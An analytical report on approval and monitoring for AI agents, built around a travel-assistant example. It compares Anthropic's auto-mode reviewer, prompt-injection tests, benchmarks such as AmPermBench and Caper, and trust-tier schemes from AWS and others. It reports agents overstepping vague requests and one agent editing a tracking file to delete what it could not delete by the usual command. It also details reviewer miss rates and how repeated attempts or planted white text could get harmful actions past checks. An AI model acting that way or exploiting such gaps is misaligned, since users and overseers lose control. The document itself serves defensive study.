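### Two screens for the same payment

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the design of the screen matters. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, and half the requests broke limits the user had set. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the full invoice data.

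| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of organising it better is less certain, since the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points and could plausibly be zero. People still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best screen. They also took twice as long as with the simplest one, which is another reason to save more detailed screens for decisions that need them.

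A poor screen for Ana's hotel payment might look like this:

```
Trip assistant wants to use "create_payment".

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

It would look exactly the same for the €590 room in the wrong week, or for a payment to an attacker. A better one might be:

```
Pay Hotel Miramar €540 now?
You can't get this money back if you cancel.

You allowed:   "One hotel, up to €600"
Room:          One room, Tue 17 to Thu 19 March
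Total:         €540, nothing more to pay at the hotel
Card:          Travel card ending 2231
Dates from:    Your calendar            [Check]
Payee from:    Trusted hotel directory  [Check]

[Pay €540 once]   [Not this hotel]   [No non-refundable rooms]
```

The enforcement point should fill in this screen from the frozen request, because a model that has read the white text might write a reassuring summary of a bad payment. Hossain and colleagues likewise take the details from a trusted record of what the agent did, and quote the user's limits word for word. If the payee's account had come from an email, the enforcement point should put the consequence at the top of the screen: "This payment would go to an account named in an email. The hotel directory lists a different account."

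The last two buttons let Ana refuse narrowly or broadly. There is no "Always allow" option because her grant covers only one hotel. Ana confirms "Pay €540 once" with her fingerprint, and the approval lapses if the price, dates or payee changes before the payment goes through.

Ana may also be on a plane and not answer. The assistant should then treat her silence as a refusal, and can reserve a room with free cancellation while it waits.

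## Using an AI model to review actions

While Ana is on the plane, another model could answer the agent's requests for her. Fixed rules can already refuse a request to open a bank letter. A model is more useful for requests that no rule covers. For example, it could judge whether "sort out the hotel" includes paying a €20 late check-in fee. Anthropic has described in detail the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

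### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's current documentation gives the order of the checks, which in outline is:

1. Ordinary code applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks an action, an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode ignores very broad "allow" rules, such as one for any Python program, because almost anything could then skip review.
2. The agent can read files, and edit those in its working folder, without a review. Some protected files are exceptions.
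3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way. If the reviewer gives no usable answer, the action doesn't run.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and tool results. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent could argue that the user had "implicitly approved" an action, and text from a malicious web page could reach the reviewer directly. A separate program scans tool results for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

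Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer everything, but the reviewer got worse at catching agents that overstepped. When Anthropic instead hid even the user's messages, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

Hiding tool results can leave the reviewer without information it needs to judge an action. Suppose Ana writes "cancel the old booking", and the assistant finds two bookings and tries to cancel number 8813. A reviewer like this one would see her sentence and the number, but not the list the number came from, so it couldn't tell whether 8813 was the right booking, or even hers. Anthropic accepts this limitation and has since used ordinary code to supply some of the missing information. For example, before running a command that might discard unsaved work in a project, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and gives the reviewer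 the result.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, and it has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material in a second stage and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

### Prohibitions and approvals

The reviewer's rules are in plain English. Anthropic divides the prohibitions into hard ones, which nothing the user writes can lift, and soft ones, which a specific request can lift. Sending private data outside is a hard prohibition by default. Force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history, is a soft one, so "force-push this branch" authorises it but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Users can also list exceptions to the soft prohibitions.

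Even a hard prohibition works only if the reviewing model recognises that an action falls under it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic therefore recommends "deny" rules, which ordinary code applies before the action reaches the reviewer. It recommends the same for limits that a user mentions in conversation. The reviewer treats "don't push" as a prohibition, but that instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Ana's "never email my bank letters" should therefore be a fixed rule.

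### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

What these rates mean in practice depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate, the expected results are roughly:

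| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |

Although the false-alarm rate is low, only about one block in six stops something harmful. A user who looks through the blocks will mostly see mistakes, and may start to overrule the reviewer by habit. The first stage alone would miss fewer than one of the ten harmful actions but raise about 850 false alarms. Adding the second stage removes about 800 of those false alarms but results in about one more miss.

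The 17% is the least certain figure here because it rests on 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic calls auto mode a big improvement for people who had turned off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. Few people seem to review actions that carefully, judging by a test in which 1,053 people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

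### After repeated blocks

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can't change these thresholds. False alarms cluster because the reviewer often lacks the same piece of information each time, such as the fact that a server belongs to the user's company. Three in a row are therefore more likely than if each action independently had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, which would make the odds one in 16 million.

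In March, Anthropic ended a run that reached a threshold if there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This gives the agent more chances to get a harmful action past the reviewer. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and about 84% in ten. Real attempts aren't independent, since the reviewer sees much the same thing each time. Still, removing the stop from unattended runs seems like a mistake.

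### The Apollo and Trajectory Labs tests

Anthropic reported two outside tests in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. The first was a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo added invented attacks to records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, and the share of all the attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

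That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so the results on a set that Apollo withheld are better evidence. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The announcement doesn't give a new false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions overall.

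Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios. The test used the public versions of both coding agents as of 17 July 2026:

| Software | Model | With a reviewer | Without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.205 | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0.09% on average |
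| Codex 0.144.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. Anthropic presents the zeros as a success for auto mode, but attacks almost never worked on these Claude models without it, so we can learn very little from the test about what the reviewer adds. The Codex results are more informative. OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

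Ten tries at one scenario also aren't independent evidence, so no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% of scenarios. The comparison between companies is limited because Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, without the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

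### Ambiguous requests

A harder test for a reviewer is an honest user who hasn't said exactly what she wants. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to do jobs such as deleting old files or cancelling stale computing jobs. Some requests named the target and others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each had a definite list of what the agent was allowed to touch. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

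| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe but allowed | Safe | Safe but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the reviewer | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The file edits show a gap in the design. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list the test system used to track its files. Edits in the working folder skip review because a developer can check them later, but a later check does little good if the edit has already deleted something. According to the current documentation, most such edits still skip review.

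The reviewer also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It was more likely to flag commands that affected many things at once than precise commands aimed at the wrong target. When a request involved a system that other people relied on, it caught more unsafe actions but also blocked far more safe ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

Ji and colleagues stress that 81% and Anthropic's 17% aren't comparable, because Anthropic's figure comes from accidents in ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test also covered only one model and four invented kinds of job, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since it was run in April. But the results show how much the reliability of an "allow" depends on the request. About 2 of the 9,952 actions allowed in the 10,000-action example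 were harmful, while 64 of the 111 actions the reviewer allowed in AmPermBench were unsafe.

Agents often overstep when requests are ambiguous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later benchmark from an overlapping team, tested five combinations of model and coding software with no approval step. The agent touched the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-target errors, and hints that an action would affect a shared system barely made the agents more cautious.

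The obvious remedy is to ask Ana which booking she means. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. That suits a long coding session, but Ana would rather answer a question than have the assistant cancel the wrong booking.

### Judging effects instead of text

A reviewer can't always tell what a command will do by reading it. For example, "make clean" might delete only temporary files in one software project but the source code in another, because each project defines the command for itself. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access and then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier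 state.

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same agent and the same reviewing model for both. Neither model was Anthropic's, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the reviewing model customers get.

| Tasks that ended in harm | Auto mode | Caper in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 682 development tasks with a hidden risk | 14.8% | 10.0% |
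| 102 tasks where a tool secretly damaged files | 62.7% | 6.9% |

In a different set-up with no approval step, 19.7% and 71.6% of tasks ended in harm, so auto mode may have helped only modestly. To check that Caper wasn't just blocking more, Wu and colleagues paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that used exactly the same command. In its original set-up outside Claude Code, Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Without the report of effects, its reviewer blocked 61.8% of them.

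The reviewer also has to judge an action's effects before they become final. YoloFS lets an agent see and undo its own changes, but 21.2% of the development tasks run with it ended in harm, slightly more than with no approval at all. This is because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

Caper works only for effects that stay on the computer. Ana's assistant can't book the Miramar as an experiment and then restore the hotel's records. For a booking like this, the nearest equivalent is to show the reviewer the enforcement point's frozen request instead of the assistant's summary. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about Caper and tried to get around it.

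### Google's Beyond Zero

Google wants to use a much wider range of evidence than one conversation. The paper *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, May 2026) describes a system that checks each action by an employee or an AI agent against what the company knows about the person, the data and the work.

Fixed rules form the "floor", a minimum level of protection that always applies. Above it, a reasoning engine checks for actions that are risky or out of character, and can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge, which is a request for more evidence. A person might have to explain why she needs a file, touch a security key or get her manager's approval. If the system detects signs of something more serious, it can also cut off some or all of her access, sometimes until the security team has interviewed her.

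There isn't time for a long analysis before every action, so models do much of it in advance. They label documents by sensitivity and use staff and project records to find out who is working on what. Fast checks then use those labels, while slower ones look for patterns across many actions.

In the paper's main example, an agent called SalesGenie may read sales reports, but tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document:

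1. Google's older system checks the agent, the person using it and her device. All are valid, so it allows access.
2. Beyond Zero finds that the person works on financial-services accounts in the Northeast, and that some of her recent requests had little to do with her job.
3. The document is "Highly Confidential", and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it. A rule says that anyone opening such a document must have a relevant work assignment, and she has none.
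4. The system issues two challenges. She must confirm that she meant the agent to open the document, and then get approval from the team that owns it.
5. She fails the challenges, a slower analysis finds further signs of trouble, and the system restricts her access.

A fairly ordinary rule about work assignments determines the outcome. The models supply the facts that the rule needs, and if they label the document wrongly, the rule won't apply.

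The paper describes a design and some scenarios, but gives no error rates, comparison with simpler rules, or count of how many challenges an employee would face. Adkins and Ramamoorthy wrote in *Going Beyond Zero* (July 2026) that early prototypes and deployments inside Google were "showing improved access abuse detection", but they gave no figures and promised further papers. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* reports that Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design-software company Canva, calls the paper aspirational and notes that Google hasn't built all the parts.

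The missing error rates matter because Valente and Zalewski want the system to handle thousands of decisions a second. Even at 1,000 a second, auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean four mistaken interventions every second, or about 346,000 a day. Google's rate could be far lower, and a challenge is milder than a refusal, but somebody still has to answer each challenge.

### Inferring intent or shrinking authority

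Beyond Zero tries to judge whether an action makes sense for this person and this job. Silverlock's Agent Access Model instead limits what the agent can do, "so there is less to judge in the first place". Under that model, SalesGenie's task would list the sales reports the agent may read. The strategy document wouldn't be on the list, so a request for it would fail without anyone having to infer the user's intent.

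Silverlock objects that an attacker who can mislead an agent with planted text may also be able to mislead a system that infers intent from the same text. This is only partly true of Beyond Zero, because a hotel's email can't change Ana's job title or project assignments in her employer's records. But Valente and Zalewski also want to use an agent's prompts and plans as evidence of what the user intends, which an attacker might influence. Auto mode reduces the problem by hiding tool results from the reviewer, although the attacker may still have shaped the tool calls the reviewer reads.

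Other critics object to any use of a model in access control. InfoQ quotes a commenter who calls non-deterministic access controls "a terrible idea", and reports practitioners' concern that such decisions are harder to predict, test and audit. Valente has defended Beyond Zero by saying that checking every action seemed like overkill until Google had hundreds of thousands of workers and millions of agents. That is a good argument for checking each action, which Silverlock also wants, but it doesn't address the concern about predictability.

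The fixed floor is a better answer, and Valente and Zalewski chose it partly because a wholly dynamic system would be hard to verify. But they also expect access to grow as well as shrink with what a person needs, and suggest that a mature system might skip the security key when behaviour looks normal. Mistaking an attacker's behaviour for normal would then remove a safeguard, whereas a false alarm only delays someone by a few minutes. Until Google publishes error rates, it would be safer to let the engine add checks but not remove them.

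An agent with little authority can still make mistakes, such as the €590 booking in the wrong week. An AI reviewer that could see Ana's calendar might catch that mistake even if nobody had written a rule about dates. Silverlock also acknowledges that limits can't stop a leak through an approved recipient whose systems an attacker controls. Google objects more broadly that fixed rules can't keep up with changes in how a company works.

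Silverlock says that the two approaches fit together, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions. Eight have nothing to do with its task, such as opening bank letters, and two are wrong versions of what the user asked for. Assume the reviewer misses 17% of the unrelated actions, as in Anthropic's test, and 70% of the wrong versions, as in AmPermBench. With broad permissions, the expected number that get through is

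8 × 0.17 + 2 × 0.70 ≈ 2.8

If a narrow grant makes the eight unrelated actions impossible, 1.4 mistakes get through. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this example narrowing the grant halves the harm even if the reviewer doesn't improve. The remaining mistakes are hard for the reviewer to spot because they resemble what the user wanted.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already combines the two approaches. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent decides, in place of the user, whether an action may cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's paper warns that this review isn't a deterministic guarantee and that it covers only requests to cross the boundary. If a developer makes the sandbox too large, Codex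 can do a lot of damage inside it without any review.

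## Raising and lowering an agent's authority on its record

After fifty good bookings, Ana might like the assistant to stop asking her about each payment. If it then books the wrong week twice, she will want it to start asking again. Trust tiers make this a rule by tying the agent's authority to evidence about it. Judging how much that evidence is worth is much harder than writing the code to move an agent between tiers, which takes only a few lines.

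### Graded access before AI agents

Access systems could give more than two answers long before language-model agents existed. *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999) describes software that takes a request and its credentials and returns an answer from an ordered list, such as "no access", "restricted access" and "full access". Removing a credential can never raise the answer, so a message lost on the network can't let a dangerous action through. Systems that grade agents on their past behaviour lack this property, because an agent's score stays too high if a report of a bad booking gets lost. They should therefore treat missing reports as a reason to lower authority.

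In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, an experiment by IBM and the US Department of Defense, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) defined the risk of an access as the probability of damage times the value of the damage. Their system allows low-risk requests and denies high-risk ones. For requests in between, it allows access with a precaution, such as closer logging or a sandbox, or counts the risk against the user's "line of risk credit". The credit lines cap an organisation's total risk, however well its users have behaved. This matters because a good reputation is weak protection; according to Cheng and colleagues, most leaks of classified information came from people with high security clearance. A later paper, *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences*, warns that malicious users may do damage before anyone mitigates the risk.

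Google assigned its employees' laptops and phones to tiers. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains that every internal service required a minimum tier, and that a device's tier depended on factors such as encryption and up-to-date security patches. A laptop without some minor patches dropped to a middle tier and lost access to some applications. One without a critical patch could contact only the services that would repair it. The system also re-evaluated a device when updates about it stopped arriving.

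Devices in higher tiers had shorter-lived credentials and more frequent checks that the user was present, because these devices could reach more sensitive data. Many proposals for agents instead reduce checks as trust grows.

Google (2019) later reported that it had started with four tiers and cut them to three because employees couldn't tell which of the two middle tiers they needed. It also found that when demotion is fast, a bug in the rules can quickly remove access from good devices.

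NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) compares two ways to decide whether to grant access. Under a criteria-based method, a request has to meet every condition. A score-based method adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold for the resource. A request that falls short may get reduced access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. NIST recommends considering recent history where possible. For example, if someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100, the system can raise an alert.

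Anyone who grades agents has to use what an agent did before to infer how it will act, such as whether Ana's assistant will book the right week next month. This can't be looked up the way Google could look up whether a laptop had a patch.

### Amazon's five measures and four tiers

In August 2026, AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* published a fairly complete design for doing this. It gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions:

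score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Accuracy means getting the expected result. Safety covers staying within limits and using only permitted tools. Consistency falls when the agent's use of tools drifts from its usual pattern. Compliance includes whether the agent gave its reasoning before acting. Efficiency falls when the agent retries unnecessarily.

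| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Every new agent starts here | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

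An agent moves up to a tier only after its score has stayed above the entry threshold for the whole 50-action window. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the tier. The agent moves down immediately if its score falls below the bottom of the tier. The five-point gap stops an agent from switching back and forth between two tiers when its score hovers around 71. Cedar rules outside the agent enforce whichever tier it holds.

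An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an agent scores 40 for safety and 95 for everything else. Its total is

0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 95 = 8 + 76 = 84

which puts it comfortably in the "trusted" tier. Even a safety score of zero would give 76, enough to be promoted into that tier. An agent that already had full access could keep it with a safety score of 55, provided it was perfect at everything else.

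AWS deals with this by setting a separate minimum score for safety. An agent that falls below it moves down, whatever its average. This is the right fix, but it works only if the minimum is high enough, and AWS doesn't say how high it should be. With a minimum of 30, the agent in the example would still be trusted.

An agent's safety score also depends on how often operators reject its proposed actions. If they reject 30%, the score can't exceed 70. This cap relies on operators rejecting bad actions, but Claude Code users approve well over 90% of permission prompts, and at that rate it would hardly constrain the score. The cap can also lower a good agent's score. If Ana turns down three hotels out of ten because she dislikes the neighbourhood, the assistant's safety score can't exceed 70, even though it did nothing unsafe.

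When agents work together, AWS uses the lowest tier in the chain, so an assistant on probation can't gain authority by working with a trusted flight agent. AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template. It reports no tests of whether agents in higher tiers cause less harm.

### TRAP's six levels

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (November 2026) does test a rule for moving agents between levels, though only in simulation. The rule, called TRAP, takes three numbers between 0 and 1: trust T, stability S and risk R. It combines them into a readiness score:

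g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

Fixed boundaries turn the score into one of six levels of authority.

| Level | Readiness score |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 or more |

At each reading, TRAP does one of three things:

1. If the score has dropped by more than 0.10 since the last reading, the agent immediately falls to the level that its new score supports.
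2. Otherwise, if the score has been at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level for three readings in a row, the agent rises by one level.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

The weights and boundaries are design choices that nobody has fitted to data, and one of them looks like a mistake. No agent can be promoted to level 5, because promotion requires a score of 0.85 and the highest possible score, with perfect trust and stability and zero risk, is 0.80.

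Suppose Ana's assistant starts with trust 0.70, stability 0.75 and risk 0.20, and then its condition gets worse:

| | Trust | Stability | Risk | Readiness score | Level supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.350 + 0.225 − 0.040 = 0.535 | 3 |
| After | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.200 + 0.171 − 0.140 = 0.231 | 1 |

If the score drops by 0.304 between two readings, the assistant falls straight to level 1. But if the same decline is spread evenly over 20 readings, each drop is only about 0.015. That never triggers the first rule, and TRAP has no other way to lower a level. The assistant would stay at level 3 for as long as the score remained at 0.231, even though that score supports level 1.

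After a sudden fall, the assistant needs three readings of at least 0.40 to reach level 2 and three of at least 0.55 to reach level 3. If it recovers fully to 0.535, it stays at level 2, even though it held level 3 with the same score before the fall. The TRAP paper finds that in each of 50 conditions, two agents with identical readings could be three levels apart because of their histories. An operator therefore learns rather little about an agent's present condition from its level.

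### What the simulation found

The TRAP simulation used 100 computer-generated sequences of trust, stability and risk, each 100 readings long, and involved no AI agent. The readings were steady at first, got worse suddenly at reading 40, and began to recover at reading 60. The simulation applied TRAP and four other policies to the same sequences. One of the four never changed the level. Two used TRAP's rule, one with only trust as the input and the other with only risk. The fourth, the "symmetric" policy, used the combined score but required three readings in a row for demotion as well as promotion.

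After the sudden decline, TRAP lowered the level immediately in every sequence, while the symmetric policy typically took two more readings. The risk-only policy was also quick, but because its single input fluctuated, it granted about 24% of its promotions while conditions were still bad.

TRAP also promoted agents again sooner, after 10.7 readings on average compared with 17.1 for the symmetric policy. These averages overstate TRAP's advantage, since they count only the first promotion, and TRAP was faster in about a third of the sequences and tied in the rest. The symmetric policy demotes an agent only when its score is 0.05 below a boundary, so it sometimes leaves the agent one level higher, where the next promotion requires a higher score. TRAP was probably faster partly because it had demoted those agents further.

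A follow-up experiment spread the same decline over more readings. It counted how many of the 20 bad readings each policy spent at a higher level than the score supported:

| Policy | Sudden decline | Over 5 readings | Over 10 readings | Over 20 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level never changes | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TRAP | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |

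TRAP was by far the best policy for a sudden decline, but for a gradual one it was no better than leaving the level unchanged. Over 20 readings it was slightly worse, because it had promoted a few agents just before the decline began.

The TRAP paper suggests combining the immediate demotion with a fallback based on the score itself, but doesn't test the combination. For a rough calculation using Ana's assistant, suppose the fallback lowers the level after three readings in a row below the current level's minimum score. In the 20-step decline, the score first drops below 0.50 at step 3 and below 0.35 at step 13, so the fallback would demote the assistant to level 2 at step 5 and to level 1 at step 15. The assistant would hold too much authority for four steps in total, compared with 18 under TRAP alone.

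Amazon's design has the opposite weakness. It would detect a slow decline because it compares the score with the bottom of the tier, but it would respond slowly to a sudden one because it averages over 50 actions. If the overall score is a plain average, an agent that has scored 90 on every action and starts scoring 40 loses one point with each bad action and keeps its "trusted" tier until the 20th. The safety floor and the prompt injection detector have to catch anything urgent before then.

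### How little a clean record proves

All these rules assume that past actions reveal how reliable an agent is. It takes a surprisingly long record to show much.

Suppose the assistant has made 50 bookings without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the bookings are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. A rate of 1% gives a clean record about 61% of the time, so such an agent would often look perfect. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set the chance at 5% and solve for p. For n clean actions,

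p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3 divided by n once n is reasonably large. If Ana makes 40 bookings a year, this gives:

| Clean bookings | Failure rate could still be as high as (95% confidence) | Time Ana needs to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% | 15 months |
| 300 | 1% | 7½ years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75 years |

On a €540 non-refundable room, a 6% failure rate would cost the user about €32 per booking on average, and a 0.1% rate would cost 54 cents. Fifty bookings without a failure might therefore justify letting the assistant reserve rooms with free cancellation, but not much more.

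A clean record is usually weaker evidence of reliability than the table suggests. Failures enter the record only if somebody notices them. If Ana spots half of the assistant's mistakes, a clean record of 50 bookings is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12%. Bookings also aren't fully independent. Fifty stays at the same hotel chain, for example, mostly test the same booking page.

A rule that promotes an agent after a clean run also gives a poor agent many chances to qualify. An agent that fails once in 20 actions has only about an 8% chance of getting its first 50 right, but roughly a 90% chance of getting 50 in a row right at some point in its first 500. If the system promotes agents as soon as they complete such a run, it will eventually promote most agents of this kind.

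Amazon's window of fifty actions may cover little work, because AWS scores each tool call. Finding and booking a hotel can easily take dozens of calls, most of them searches, so the window might span a single afternoon and include just one payment.

The obvious solution is to pool users' records. A vendor with 10,000 users could collect 3,000 bookings in a few days, as long as every user has the same version of the assistant. However, a pooled record doesn't reflect Ana's preferences, and a mistake that occurs only with unusual trips may barely show up in the average. The vendor also benefits when the record looks good, so an outside party should check how the vendor counts failures.

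### When the vendor changes the model

A long record is useful only while it describes the agent Ana is using, and the vendor can replace the model overnight. Google's BeyondCorp treated a device as a different one if its certificate changed, even if every other identifier stayed the same.

AWS tests each new version of an agent before release, whenever the prompt, configuration or tools change. It also puts every new agent on probation, whatever its test results, but doesn't say whether a new version counts as a new agent. Resetting the record with each version would be safe but nearly useless for Ana. With monthly updates, her assistant would make three or four bookings per version and never leave the lowest tier. Keeping the whole record would be convenient, but it would give the new model credit for work it didn't do.

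Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, offers a way between the two. The proposal separates two questions about each piece of evidence: whether it is still valid, and whether it applies to present conditions. A genuine test of model M₁ remains a genuine test after the vendor switches to M₂. It just no longer supports a claim about the agent in use. In symbols, the evidence that counts at time t is

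E*ₜ = {e ∈ Eₜ : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)}

where Eₜ is all the available evidence and Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings. The evidence in E*ₜ supports certain claims, such as "this model handles hotel payments reliably". The user's policy then determines how much authority those claims justify, always under a ceiling that the user set in advance.

For Ana's assistant, the evidence might look like this after an update:

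| Evidence | Still valid? | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 good bookings by the old model | Yes | No, the model has changed |
| Prompt-injection tests of the new model | Yes | Yes |
| A security check of the payment software that expired last month | No | No |
| 12 good refundable bookings by the new model | Yes | Yes, but only for refundable rooms |

If Ana's policy requires a long payment record before the assistant can pay unattended, the assistant goes back to asking her about non-refundable rooms but can keep booking refundable ones. Once the new model has a long enough record of its own, the assistant can stop asking. Her €600 limit stays the same throughout.

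An agent can also lose authority without changing. In Shajari's main example, a trading agent tested in calm markets faces a severe disruption that pushes prices outside the range of the tests. Its model, tools and credentials are the same, but the test results no longer apply. The system might lower the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval, or let it only make recommendations.

An agent's limit may shrink after the system approves an order but before the order goes out. Shajari handles this by numbering each state of the agent's authority, so an order approved under number 41 fails if the current number is 42. The system can then reconsider the order under the new limit. Without this check, an agent could keep spending under authority it had lost.

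The idea is sound and improves on a single score because Ana can see which piece of evidence stopped applying. The tests behind it are narrow. Shajari ran a prototype through scripted scenarios with a simulated stockbroker, which showed that the software follows its rules in those scenarios. The approach also depends on someone listing what each piece of evidence assumes. If nobody recorded that the booking tests used only European hotels, the system won't detect that they don't cover Ana's trip to Japan. Agents that store memories or learn new skills also change without any update, so someone has to decide which of those changes matter.

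### Small errands, hostile emails and padded scores

Good conduct on small tasks may not carry over to large ones. An agent in Amazon's lowest tier, for example, can only read and list, so even a perfect record there gives no direct evidence of how it would write, pay or delete. Someone should therefore watch an agent's first few payments after promotion more closely than its earlier reading.

A dishonest operator could exploit the same gap by running an agent that makes fifty honest €20 taxi bookings, earning a good score at little cost, and then using that score to steal €2,000. The risk credit in Cheng and colleagues' system limits the loss even when the record is excellent. A rule that evidence supports only similar actions of similar size also helps, because fifty taxi rides would then earn the agent more freedom only with taxis.

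Hostile input is a more serious objection, because it can change an agent's behaviour from one action to the next. Suppose one hotel email in 200 contains an attack like the white text that asked for Ana's bank statement. There is about a 78% chance that fifty hotel emails would include no attack, in which case the assistant's clean record would show only how it treats honest hotels. Its score would fall only after it had mishandled an attack, and by then it may already have sent the statement.

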